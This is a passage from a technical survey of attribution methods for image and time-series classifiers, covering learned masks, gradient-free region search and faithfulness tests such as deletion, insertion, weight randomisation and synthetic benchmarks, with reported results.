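The last row probably shows the loophole, since a weak penalty on the replacement left almost every important cell unmarked. The right settings are easy to recognise on these data because the important cells are known, but a user with a real recording can't check the settings this way.

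On the hospital records, Enguehard replaced the top 20% of cells with each patient's average and measured the change in prediction by cross-entropy, where higher is better. ExtremalMask scored 0.118, and the other methods scored between 0.093 and 0.098. A version of ExtremalMask that replaced cells with zeros and learned only the mask scored 0.116, so the learned replacement adds very little.

Enguehard suggests this is because Dynamask uses the patient's own average, whereas zero in these standardised data is the average over all patients. Many measurements barely change during a stay, so the patient's own average preserves most of the information that the method is meant to remove.

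### ContraLSP: a contrasting replacement

Even with a penalty, a learned replacement may stay close to the input and still reveal the class. Zeros and averages avoid this but can be off-distribution. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, address both problems with ContraLSP, which pushes each replacement towards series of a different kind. It divides the replacements for all the series into two groups by similarity and adds the loss

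C = max(0, d_other − d_own − b) + Σ |r|,

where d_other and d_own are a replacement's average distances to samples from the other group and from its own, and b is 1. The first term is positive only when the replacement is more than b further from the other group than from its own.

ContraLSP also changes the mask. Each cell has a gate

m = min(1, max(0, μ + ε)),

where μ is a learned number and ε is random noise during training. The penalty G is the expected number of gates above zero. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a gate with μ = 0.5 costs 0.84 and one with μ = 1 costs 0.98. ExtremalMask's penalty would charge 0.5 and 1, so leaving a gate half open saves much less in ContraLSP, and most gates end up nearly open or nearly closed. A second network adjusts μ to follow trends over time, which replaces Dynamask's penalty on jumps. The full objective is the prediction error plus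 αG + βC, averaged over all the series, so the method needs a collection of recordings even if the user wants to explain only one.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a known formula and few important time steps. ContraLSP's recall was 0.97, compared with 0.88 for ExtremalMask. When half the series followed a different formula, recall was 0.94 and 0.83. On hidden-state data, removing the contrastive loss lowered precision only from 0.90 to 0.88, while removing the trend network lowered it to 0.77. The trend network's smoothing contributed more than the contrasting replacement for which the method is named.

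### Fourteen methods on two intensive-care patients

Yadav and Subbian (2025) make the strongest recent argument for learned masks in medicine in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*. They compared 14 methods of explaining a model that predicts, every five minutes, whether a patient's circulation will fail within 12 hours. The model is CrossFormer, a small transformer that they modified so that each prediction uses only current and earlier data. They tested the methods on two patients with several periods of circulatory failure during a seven-day stay. The methods included occlusion, Dynamask, ExtremalMask and several that use gradients, but not LIME, KernelSHAP or RISE.

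The first failure they describe comes from the number of predictions. A stay has 231 measurements at each of 2,016 time steps, or 465,696 cells. Most methods produce a separate map of all these cells for each prediction. This gives almost a billion scores per class, and there is no agreed way to combine them. Maps for predictions five minutes apart differed sharply, although the patient's condition could hardly have changed. The gradient methods also assigned most of the importance to the current moment and almost none to the hours before.

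Yadav and Subbian add that occlusion and similar methods gave scores to measurements taken after the prediction. In a model that never uses later data, replacing a later value can't change an earlier output, so these scores must come from how the software calculates or combines them, for example over a window that covers both earlier and later steps.

The second problem is that scores from some methods designed for time series change abruptly over time. FIT, which measures how each new observation shifts the prediction, gave importance scores that jumped from step to step. RETAIN, which uses a network's attention weights, marked nearly everything as important, but only after the failure had begun. Dynamask and ExtremalMask each produced one map for the whole stay. Their scores varied less and rose as the onset approached, so Yadav and Subbian recommend learned masks.

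This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the maps were judged by eye and nobody knows which measurements the model used. Dynamask's smoothness is partly built in, since its objective penalises jumps even if the model does switch from one measurement to another. ExtremalMask has no such penalty, so its smooth maps are slightly better evidence. The comparison is also uneven, because one mask for 2,016 predictions doesn't explain the same thing as a map for one prediction. The study does show that a single map is much easier to use when a model makes a new prediction every five minutes.

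### What a learned mask gives up

Unlike LIME and KernelSHAP, these masks need gradients, which a model behind a commercial interface usually doesn't provide.

The mask values also carry less information than Shapley values. They don't add up to the prediction, so a value of 0.9 doesn't mean that a part contributed 90% of the prediction. If a mask is found by preserving the original prediction, its values also don't show whether a part raised or lowered that prediction. Enguehard acknowledges that ExtremalMask can't distinguish a measurement that raises the predicted risk of death from one that lowers it.

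The learned mask depends on the objective as well as the penalties and the starting point. When Enguehard switched ExtremalMask from preservation to a form of deletion on the hidden-state data, precision fell from 0.89 to 0.35, while recall rose from 0.78 to 0.86. Running more iterations doesn't remove this kind of variation, whereas drawing more samples reduces the random error in SHAP.

A learned replacement can also trigger the prediction on its own. For an ECG that a network classifies as atrial fibrillation, the replacement could contain its own irregular rhythm. The network would then make the same prediction with hardly any of the original recording, and the mask would mark far too little. A simple check is to run the network on the replacement alone, with every mask value at zero. If the output is still "atrial fibrillation", the mask can't be trusted.

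### Searching for regions without gradients

Gu and colleagues, whose definitions of sufficiency and necessity appear in the discussion of occlusion, search for a set of regions using only the model's outputs. The usual search is greedy. It repeatedly adds whichever region raises the output most until all are ranked, which takes about 4,000 model runs for 64 regions. A greedy search can start badly when regions raise the output only in combination. If all three lions are necessary, no single lion raises the output, so the first choice is arbitrary.

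Their method TRACE looks for a whole set of k regions at once:

1. Give every region the same chance of selection.
2. Draw a batch of random masks that each keep exactly k regions, and run the model on them.
3. Take the highest-scoring masks and raise the chances of the regions that appear in them most often.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds and return the best mask found.

The user can stop at this set or use it as the starting point for a greedy search that ranks the regions. The insertion test adds regions back in order of rank and averages the output over the steps. Starting from TRACE's set raised this average from 0.843 to 0.868 for one version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and from 0.841 to 0.848 for ResNet-101. It also took fewer model runs than the plain greedy search. On ResNet-101, however, the deletion result worsened from 0.130 to 0.142, because the search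 scored sets only by their sufficiency and not by how much removing them lowers the output.

A second method, CoPAIR, merges neighbouring regions into larger groups and tries the best groups in pairs. It was a better starting point than TRACE for another version of CLIP, with an insertion score of 0.704 compared with 0.685.

TRACE can also correct errors. Gu and colleagues took 270 cases in which a vision-language model wrongly described a picture, and applied one TRACE mask to each picture. The model then answered correctly in 255 cases, compared with 196 for IGOS++, a gradient-based mask method. Since TRACE tries many masks and keeps the best, this shows that a helpful selection of regions nearly always exists, but it doesn't explain the original mistake. The user must also choose k in advance, and results vary slightly between runs.

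### Training a network to rank the pixels

In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) present AHA, a method that trains a second network to produce the attribution directly, as FastSHAP does for Shapley values. This avoids a new search for every image. The training objective is the average output in the deletion test minus the average output in the insertion test.

These tests depend on the order of the scores, which changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. Schinagl and colleagues replace the strict order with a soft one, in which each region belongs to each rank to some degree. For example, a region could belong to first place with degree 0.7 and to second place with degree 0.3. Adding up each region's degrees for the first k places gives a soft mask of the top k regions that changes smoothly with the scores.

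This training could also produce artefacts, so the method ranks the cells of a grid instead of single pixels, and changes the grid's size and position at random. A further penalty discourages isolated peaks. The table shows results for a vision transformer on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. TIS removes sets of image patches, and MDA optimises the order of the patches separately for each image.

| Method | Deletion, lower is better | Insertion, higher is better | Seconds per image |
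|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| AHA with 3 refinement steps | 0.121 | 0.649 | 0.547 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.645 |

The refinement steps briefly continue the training on the image being explained. The times exclude the original training, which the user must repeat for every new model. That training needs suitable images and access to the model's gradients. AHA also has an advantage in this comparison because its training optimises deletion and insertion, the two measures in the table. Schinagl and colleagues report gains on other measures too, but they acknowledge that deletion and insertion are only proxies for a good explanation and depend on what replaces the removed pixels.

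## Testing whether an attribution is faithful

Nobody knows the true reasons behind a deep network's prediction, so an attribution can't be compared with a correct answer. Each test below instead checks a property that a faithful attribution should have. The tests appear in the order a practitioner would run them, from least to most computation.

### Repeat the explanation

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, show four attribution maps of one ECG prediction that look very different. Two of them come from KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling, which estimate the same quantity. If both methods divided the signal into the same parts and replaced removed parts with the same values, any difference between their maps is sampling error.

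One can measure this error by running the method about ten times with new random seeds and computing the standard deviation of each part's score. If two parts score 0.21 and 0.19 on average, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, a single run will put them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. For learned masks, the starting mask should vary too. Occlusion returns the same map every time, so its lack of variation is not evidence that it is faithful.

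Max-sensitivity measures how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. If φ(x) is the list of scores for input x, it is

max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ over all changes δ smaller than a chosen limit,

and software usually rescales the result so that inputs are comparable. Lower is better. Nobody can try every δ, and Nishankar and colleagues used three altered copies per image, which will usually underestimate the true maximum.

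A method that returned the same map for every image would get a perfect score of zero. In Nishankar and colleagues' tests, the most stable method on one vision transformer was attention rollout, which traces a network's attention weights, and its maps were nearly flat. A high score isn't always a fault either, because a small change in the input sometimes does change what the model uses. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo, 2024) describes newer versions of the score that also account for how much the model's output and internal representation changed.

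### Compare with random scores

Any test result should be compared with the result of the same test when the parts are given random scores. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) found in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that many popular methods did no better than random scores on large image datasets. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), SHAP's average result on an insertion test was worse than that of random scores. Part of the reason may be a mismatch between the random noise the test used to fill in missing features and the values SHAP used to replace them.

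Random attribution can score high on some tests. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies inside a box drawn around the object. Nishankar and colleagues found that random points hit 61% of the time, because the boxes covered 59% of the average image. They also measured the share of the attribution that falls inside the object's exact outline, where random attribution scores only 0.18.

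The random map must use the same parts as the method under test. Deleting random single pixels damages the texture of the whole image, while deleting random superpixels leaves large areas intact, so the two floors differ. Chen and colleagues addressed a related problem in their work on mains voltage. They always deleted as many samples at a time as one occlusion window contains, so that no method gained from having finer scores.

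### Randomise the model's weights

If an attribution describes what a network has learned, it should change when the learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this into a test:

1. Compute the attribution for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and compute the attribution again.
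3. Continue down the network, one layer at a time, until every weight is random.
4. Compare each map with the original, for example by the rank correlation of their scores.

Guided Backpropagation, which passes gradients back through the network and drops the negative ones, produced practically the same map throughout. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. The maps from plain gradients changed as they should.

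Comparing the scores was a better way to judge the result than looking at the maps, where outlines from the picture can be misleading. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been randomized, even though the rank correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. The outline remained because the method multiplies gradients by the picture itself. LIME has a similar weakness, since its superpixels follow the edges in the picture whatever the network does.

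A companion test shuffles the training labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to memorise more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Because these labels were unrelated to the images' real classes, the networks' maps should have differed from those of networks trained on the true labels. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its class.

Both tests can fail a method because of a property of the data. If each image shows one object on a plain background, even a random network can only respond to the object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation passed on these images because its maps highlighted whichever object determined the label.

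Adebayo and colleagues tested gradient-based methods by randomising the model's weights. Occlusion, RISE, LIME and SHAP use only the model's outputs, which change when the weights are randomised, so these methods should pass easily. All the methods compared in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) did pass on synthetic images. But passing is weak evidence of faithfulness, since scores can depend on the weights and still rank the parts badly. Someone who can only send inputs to a commercial model also can't run the test.

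### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test removes parts of the input in order of their scores, highest first, and records the model's output after each step. The insertion test starts with every part replaced and restores them in the same order. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly in the first test and rise quickly in the second. Each test is usually summarized by the area under the curve of output against the fraction of parts removed or restored, so a good ranking has a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

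Take the earlier photograph of three lions (A, B and C) and a strip of grass (D), where the output is 0.9 if at least one lion is visible, plus 0.1 for the grass. Deleting in the order A, B, C, D gives the outputs 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.1 and 0. Each step covers a quarter of the horizontal axis, and the first and last outputs count half, so the area is

(0.5 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.1 + 0) / 4 = 0.65.

Restoring the parts in this order gives 0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, and an area of 0.80.

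| Order | Deletion area, lower is better | Insertion area, higher is better |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| D, A, B, C | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| A, D, B, C | 0.825 | 0.85 |
| Average over all orders | 0.78 | 0.78 |

SHAP ranks the lions first and beats the average for random rankings on both tests. Occlusion ranks the grass first and does worse than random on both, although its scores correctly measure how much the model's output changes when each region is hidden on its own.

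The best order also differs between the two tests. For deletion, it is all three lions and then the grass, because the output stays high until the last lion is gone. For insertion, it is one lion and then the grass, because the other two lions add nothing to the output. The best insertion order does worse than a random order on deletion.

If both tests use the same replacement, inserting parts in one order produces the same images as deleting them in the opposite order. Petsiuk and colleagues, who proposed this pair of tests along with RISE, used different replacements. They inserted parts into a blurred copy of the image, because on a plain canvas the shape of the inserted region can affect the classification. For example, an oval piece of a photograph on grey may look like a printed balloon. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what a small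 blurred region contains from its surroundings.

Other methods besides AHA also optimise these areas directly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) searches for the ranking with the largest insertion area minus deletion area, and evaluates it with two replacements because the result depends on which one is used. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) also optimises the insertion curve, then examines the network's hidden layers to see how the network computes the score. A large insertion area shows that the restored pixels are sufficient for the output, but the network may still process those partial images differently from the original photograph.

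### Faithfulness correlation

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the scores. Faithfulness correlation also uses their size:

1. Choose a random set of parts of a fixed size and replace them.
2. Record the drop in output and the sum of the removed parts' scores.
3. Repeat many times and compute the correlation between the drops and the sums.

A perfect result is 1, but in the lion example the result depends on the size of the sets. Removing any two lions changes nothing, while removing one lion and the grass lowers the output by 0.1. SHAP's sums for these sets are 0.6 and 0.4, so its correlation is −1. Occlusion's sums are 0 and 0.1, so its correlation is 1. With sets of three, removing all the lions lowers the output by 0.9 and removing any other set lowers it by 0.1, so SHAP's correlation becomes 1 and occlusion's becomes −1.

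Nishankar and colleagues removed 224 scattered pixels at a time, less than half a percent of each image, and repeated this 20 times. The average correlations for all methods and networks lay between −0.07 and 0.09, and a statistical test could not distinguish the methods. The correlations for single images had a standard deviation of about 0.22 to 0.25. Correlations computed from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers would have a standard deviation of about 1/√19 ≈ 0.23, so the measurements look like pure noise. Nishankar and colleagues also discarded the signs of the scores before testing, which makes evidence against a class look like evidence for it. Larger regions and more repetitions might give a usable result, but they did not try other settings.

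### AUCSE and its F-score for time series

InterpretTime, which Papadeas and colleagues used to compare segmentations, is Turbé and colleagues' version of the deletion test for time series. It replaces time steps in stages, originally with random noise, and measures the relative drop in the probability S of the predicted class:

(S(original) − S(altered)) / S(original).

AUCSE is the area under the curve of this drop against the fraction of time steps replaced, so a higher value is better. For the order A, B, C, D in the lion example, AUCSE would be 1 − 0.65 = 0.35.

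The test replaces only time steps with positive scores. It then extends the last measured drop to the end of the axis, which rewards a method that achieves a large drop with few time steps. Occlusion gives each lion a score of zero, so the test would remove only the grass. The drop would stay at 0.1, and the area would be 0.09.

The F-score also checks the low end of the ranking. If T is the area when the highest-scoring steps go first and B is the area when the lowest-scoring steps go first, it is

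F = T(1 − B) / (T + 1 − B).

F is half the usual harmonic mean of T and 1 − B, so its maximum is 0.5. For the order A, B, C, D, T is 0.35, B is 0.20 and F is 0.24.

Turbé and colleagues also check whether the sizes of the scores are right. If the top time steps hold 30% of the positive scores, replacing them should cause 30% of the total drop. This is true only if effects are additive. In the lion example, each lion has 30% of the SHAP total but removing one causes no drop, so the check would mark exact Shapley values as wrong.

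An average AUCSE can hide complete failures. Wei and colleagues applied Deep SHAP to a synthetic dataset and replaced the top 15% of time steps. The average drop was 0.66, but they show two series where the drop was close to zero and the marked steps were scattered across the whole series. A doctor explaining one patient's ECG needs to know how often this happens, so Wei and colleagues recommend plotting the distribution of drops as well as the average. Part of the spread comes from the model, because a prediction near the decision boundary changes more easily than a confident one.

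### A test can favour the method it resembles

An attribution method and a deletion test both remove parts of the input and record the model's output. If both remove parts in the same way, the method has an advantage in the test that has little to do with the model. Chen and colleagues, for example, also report the rank correlation between the windows' scores and the drops in output when each window is removed alone. Ordinary occlusion uses those same drops as its scores, so it is bound to do well.

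How a deletion test alters the pixels affects its result even for a linear model. Suppose the model gives two pixels weights of 1 and 3, and their values are 5 and 1. Setting each pixel to zero changes the output by 5 and 3, respectively. Adding random noise with an average of 0.5 changes it by 0.5 and 1.5 on average, which reverses the pixels' ranking. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove more generally in *Back to the Baseline* that, for linear models, occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients get the best possible deletion score when the test uses zeros, while plain gradients do so when it adds uniform noise.

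They found the same instability in deep networks. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs and repeated the deletion test with different replacements, including noise, constant colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. The methods' ranking changed considerably depending on the replacement used.

Insertion rankings were much more stable, but probably for a bad reason. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels, and about 80% of the area under its curve came from steps at which the image was still far off-distribution. For deletion, about 80% of the area came from steps at which the image was still fairly normal. Picard and colleagues conclude that insertion favours methods whose top pixels quickly make the image look normal to the network, whichever replacement the test uses.

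Researchers have tried to fix this in several ways.

**Retraining after removal.** Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which removes the top-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network has trained on altered images, the test images are not off-distribution, so a fall in accuracy means that the removed pixels carried information. On artificial data with the informative features ranked last, accuracy held until ROAR had removed 75% of the features, when only the informative ones were left.

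ROAR takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method and removal level, so comparing ten methods at five levels would take 250 training runs. ROAR also tests a retrained network instead of the one that needs explaining. If an image shows three lions and two are removed, the new network can learn to rely on the third. Hooker and colleagues note that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is gone. Turbé and colleagues argue that ROAR describes the dataset more than the original network.

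*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can also use the shape of the holes. If an attribution marks lions precisely, removing the marked pixels leaves a lion-shaped hole. The retrained network can recognise the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the test gives the precise attribution a bad score.

ROAD (Remove and Debias) fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. This makes the edges of the removed region harder to detect, and the test can use the original network without retraining. Large removed regions still become smooth patches unlike any real photograph. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD have a persistent bias related to how blurry an attribution map is. Blurring a map cannot add information about the network, so a test that rewards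 blurring is measuring something other than faithfulness.

Turbé and colleagues add random amounts of noise to the time series during training and use the same noise in the test, so the network has already been trained on series altered this way. This avoids retraining the network for each attribution method but, like training on images with blacked-out patches, it doesn't help with an existing black-box model.

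The test can be repeated with several replacements, such as zeros, averages and noise. If the same method wins with all of them, its lead doesn't depend on which one is used, but if the winners differ, the test gives no overall answer. Papadeas and colleagues used several replacements partly because they had left out the noise during training.

A faithfulness test can use the same parts and replacement as the attribution method, so that both evaluate the same function v. Such a test shows whether the scores summarise v well, but not whether v describes the model's behaviour on real inputs. It also makes methods with different replacements hard to compare.

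A related measure, symmetric relevance gain, is the area under the deletion curve when the lowest-scoring parts are removed first minus the area when the highest-scoring parts are removed first. In the lion example this is 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15. An earlier study of six methods proposed it to make rankings more consistent, but Picard and colleagues tested more methods and replacements and found that it did not fully do so.

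Picard and colleagues want a replacement for masked pixels that removes information without pushing the image off-distribution. None of the existing replacements they tested did both. An image made entirely of replacement pixels should give nearly equal outputs for every class, but for most replacements the network confidently predicted some class. They instead generate an image that produces no activity in the network's last hidden layer and take the replacement pixels from it. They report a better compromise between the two goals than with existing replacements, but generating the image requires access to the network's internals.

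### Data with a known answer

Researchers can avoid the problem of replacements by building data in which they know where the evidence is. FunnyBirds, which Nishankar and colleagues list among earlier benchmarks, consists of computer-generated pictures of birds, with each class defined by a combination of body parts, such as a beak, wings and feet. The software can redraw a bird without its beak, leaving no grey patch or blurred edge, and the drop in output shows how much the model relied on the beak. However, this test, like occlusion, measures the effect of removing a single part, and a bird without a beak is off-distribution unless the training set contains such birds.

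For time series, Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, provides a Python package that builds each series as

x = n + f,

where n is a background, such as random noise or a seasonal pattern, and f is a feature that is zero outside a chosen window. In the package's main example, series of one class contain a single smooth pulse and those of the other contain a burst of oscillation. Both features last 30% of the series and start at a random time, so the position doesn't reveal the class. The package records the window for every series and compares it with the attribution. One measure is the share of the total attribution inside the window. Another takes as many top-scoring steps as the window has and counts how many of them fall inside it.

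Turbé and colleagues built a harder dataset, with six channels of 500 time steps. Two channels, chosen at random, each contain a wave lasting 100 steps, and the class depends on whether the two waves' frequencies add up to at least 60. The other channels may contain square waves as distractions. A network has to use both waves, so an attribution method that marks only one has missed part of the evidence.

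### When removal tests and known locations disagree

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) checked whether removal tests agree with known feature locations. They built eight datasets of noisy series with 150 time steps. Each dataset used one of four features: a shift in level, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. In half the datasets the feature was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other half it was twice as long.

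They trained two networks on each dataset and explained the predictions with plain gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. They then scored every attribution in two ways:

- The degradation score replaces time steps with zeros or noise, once from the lowest score up and once from the highest score down. It is the average difference in the predicted probability between the two runs.
- The location score measures how well the attribution separates time steps inside the window from those outside. They rescaled it so that random scores give 0 and perfect ones give 1.

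The location score was higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, whereas the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six. Within each class, the average correlation between the two scores was weak, ranging from −0.18 to 0.29. The table shows occlusion's results for a ResNet on sine waves of different strength, with zeros as the replacement in the degradation test.

| | Class 0, weak wave | Class 1, strong wave |
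|---|---|---|
| Location score | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Degradation score | 0.56 | 0.23 |

According to Baer and colleagues, the two scores disagree because they measure different properties. The degradation score measures how sensitive the model is to the marked steps, and the location score measures whether those steps contain the planted feature. A network may need only part of the feature. For instance, it can detect a shift in level from its edges alone. An attribution that marks only the edges then gets a low location score even if it is faithful.

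The network's default prediction may also affect the scores. For the same ResNet and dataset, the degradation scores with both gradient methods were close to zero for class 1 but above 0.5 for class 0. This would happen if the network tended to predict class 1 when the wave was missing, because removing time steps could then hardly lower the probability of class 1, however good the ranking. Running the network on a series of zeros would test this. An average over both classes hides the difference, so the results of removal tests should be given separately for each class.

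The data may also contain evidence of the class besides the planted feature. Baer warns that the way the data are generated can introduce shortcuts, and normalisation could create one. Suppose the software rescales each series to a standard deviation of 1, and a shift in level covers 40% of the series. If the shift is as large as the noise's standard deviation, rescaling reduces the noise's standard deviation from 1 to 0.90. If the shift is twice as large, rescaling reduces it to 0.71. A network could then use the noise level anywhere in the series to tell the classes apart. A faithful attribution for such a network would spread over the whole series and get a location score near zero.

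Location scores depend on the assumption that the model uses the same feature that generated the label. High accuracy supports this only if the data contain no other clue to the label. One check is to keep each series' rescaled background, replace the planted window with more noise of the same strength, and run the trained network again. If it still predicts the class better than chance, it is using a shortcut, and the recorded window is not a correct answer for that network.

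## What studies on images found

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers under one protocol. The methods included occlusion, RISE and LIME, but not KernelSHAP. ResNet-50 was the only purely convolutional network. The other seven were vision transformers or hybrids, which cut a picture into patches and combine information across them using attention. The test images were 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet that records the outline of each object.

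Nishankar and colleagues list six earlier benchmarks, only two of which covered removal-based methods. Only FunnyBirds (2023) tested such methods on both a convolutional network and a transformer under the same conditions. It used computer-generated birds, so it could not show how the methods rank on photographs.

The table gives the range of each method's results over the eight networks.

| Method | Max-sensitivity, lower is steadier | Faithfulness estimate, higher is better | Networks with a negative estimate | Peak inside the object's box | Seconds per image |
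|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.19 to 0.44 | −0.009 to 0.243 | 1 | 0.68 to 0.92 | 0.7 |
| Occlusion | 0.71 to 1.45 | −0.045 to 0.234 | 2 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 11.0 |
| LIME | 1.27 to 3.18 | −0.255 to 0.097 | 4 | 0.80 to 0.94 | 1.5 |

The faithfulness estimate replaces the image's values 448 at a time and measures how well their attribution scores match the resulting changes in the model's output. A negative estimate means high-scoring values tended to affect the output less than low-scoring ones.

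Nishankar and colleagues do not state how many masks each method used, how large the masked parts were or what replaced them. The methods almost certainly used different numbers of masks, since occlusion took 16 times as long as RISE.

### Why RISE looks so steady

RISE was the most stable method on all eight networks, with occlusion second and LIME third. The same order is unlikely to occur eight times by chance. LIME's max-sensitivity was also very high. On six networks it exceeded 1.41, the value for two maps of equal magnitude that mark completely different parts of the image.

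Some of the gap probably comes from how max-sensitivity is calculated. It divides the change in a map by the size of the map, so the large background in RISE maps lowers the result. In the earlier example with three lions, each lion scored 0.95 on a background of 0.84. If a slight change to the photograph moves a lion's score by 0.05, that is about 5% of the score but about 45% of the part above the background.

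Nishankar and colleagues rescale every map to run from 0 to 1, which should remove the background, but the background was probably still present in RISE's maps. Those maps had a sparseness of only 0.02 to 0.04, where 0 means all pixels score the same and a value close to 1 means a few pixels hold all the attribution. A map that ran from 0 to 1 would hardly score so low.

Random sampling may also explain part of the gap. Nishankar and colleagues fixed the random seed for RISE but do not list LIME among the methods with a fixed seed. If LIME drew new masks for every altered copy of the image, its score includes sampling error as well as sensitivity to changes in the image. Its superpixel borders may also have moved between copies, because LIME computes them from the image.

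### Two faithfulness scores that settle little

Nishankar and colleagues used the Friedman test to check whether the measures could distinguish between the 11 methods that run on all eight networks. The test ranks the methods on each network and determines whether their average ranks differ more than they would if the ranks were shuffled.

For faithfulness correlation, the test gave p = 0.57, so differences this large would arise by chance more than half the time. The measure's values looked like pure noise, and a method that scored well on one network often scored badly on another.

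For the faithfulness estimate, the test gave p = 0.011, which would normally count as significant. But Nishankar and colleagues tested five measures, and five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of at least one false positive. The usual correction multiplies the p-value by five, which gives 0.055, just above the 0.05 threshold. They call this result inconclusive rather than evidence that the methods are equally faithful, because eight networks give the test little power.

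LIME's negative estimates may also be partly due to the discarded signs of its scores. Suppose a superpixel showing a tiger's stripes lowers the output for "lion", and LIME correctly gives it a large negative coefficient. Without its sign, the coefficient implies that removing the stripes should sharply lower the output, but removing them raises it. Occlusion has the same problem, while RISE largely avoids it because its scores are averages of probabilities, which are never negative.

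The sample may also be smaller than 1,000 for some networks. The pointing-game score is the share of images whose highest-scoring pixel lies inside the object's box. For five of the eight networks, 53 of the 55 scores are multiples of 0.02. Fifty images would produce this pattern, whereas with 1,000 images about half the scores should end in an odd digit. If those scores come from 50 images, a hit rate of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.06, and a difference of 0.1 between two methods could easily be due to chance.

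### Rankings that change with the network

Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods on each network by their pointing-game scores and compared the rankings for every pair of networks. On a scale where 0 means unrelated rankings and 1 means identical ones, the average rank correlation was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48). The correlation was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, an efficient transformer.

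The clearest failures came from methods that use a network's internals. Grad-CAM, for example, builds its map from the feature maps of a late layer, weighted by their gradients. The map's highest-scoring pixel lay inside the object's box for 98% of images on ResNet-50 but only 55% on EfficientViT-B2, below the 61% for random points. EfficientViT has a form of attention that needs less computation and in which every location uses information from the whole image. Nishankar and colleagues found that its last feature maps were much flatter than those of Swin-B, another transformer, which may be why the peak often lands in the background.

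Occlusion, RISE and LIME don't depend on feature maps, but their order changed too:

| Network | Occlusion | RISE | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Swin-B | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

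Occlusion scored best of all the methods on EfficientViT-B1 but barely beat random points on MaxViT-S. One possible reason is that networks differ in how much duplicated evidence they use, which can leave an occlusion map almost blank, so its highest point may fall almost anywhere. Nishankar and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they can't separate the effect of a network's design from that of its size because the networks range from about 9 to 88 million parameters.

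The pointing game only requires the attribution's peak to fall inside a box around the object, which is a weaker requirement than keeping the attribution inside the object's exact outline. On three networks where Grad-CAM had a perfect pointing-game score of 1.00, only 51% to 60% of its attribution lay inside the outline. Nishankar and colleagues did not run this stricter test on occlusion, RISE or LIME because of the computation it would take.

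### LIME and KernelSHAP on the same superpixels

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) supplies the missing comparison with KernelSHAP and also scores LIME against exact object outlines. The paper proposes new methods that pass attribution backwards through a network's layers, with LIME and KernelSHAP as baselines. Both baselines used 80 SLIC superpixels per image and were tested on three networks with 565 photographs from ImageNet-S.

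LIME and KernelSHAP used the same superpixels, but LIME used 1,000 altered images and KernelSHAP used about 2,200. LIME filled each removed superpixel with its own mean colour, while KernelSHAP used the mean colour of the whole image, so the two methods explained different functions v.

| Measure | ViT-B/16: LIME | ViT-B/16: KernelSHAP | VGG-16: LIME | VGG-16: KernelSHAP | ResNet-50: LIME | ResNet-50: KernelSHAP |
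|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attribution inside the outline | 0.535 | 0.565 | 0.603 | 0.559 | 0.553 | 0.558 |
| Peak inside the outline | 0.897 | 0.961 | 0.972 | 0.954 | 0.926 | 0.965 |
| Share of the top 1,000 pixels inside the outline | 0.686 | 0.823 | 0.814 | 0.820 | 0.716 | 0.818 |
| Pixel flipping, lower is better | 7.68 | 7.50 | 12.62 | 12.82 | 5.99 | 5.81 |
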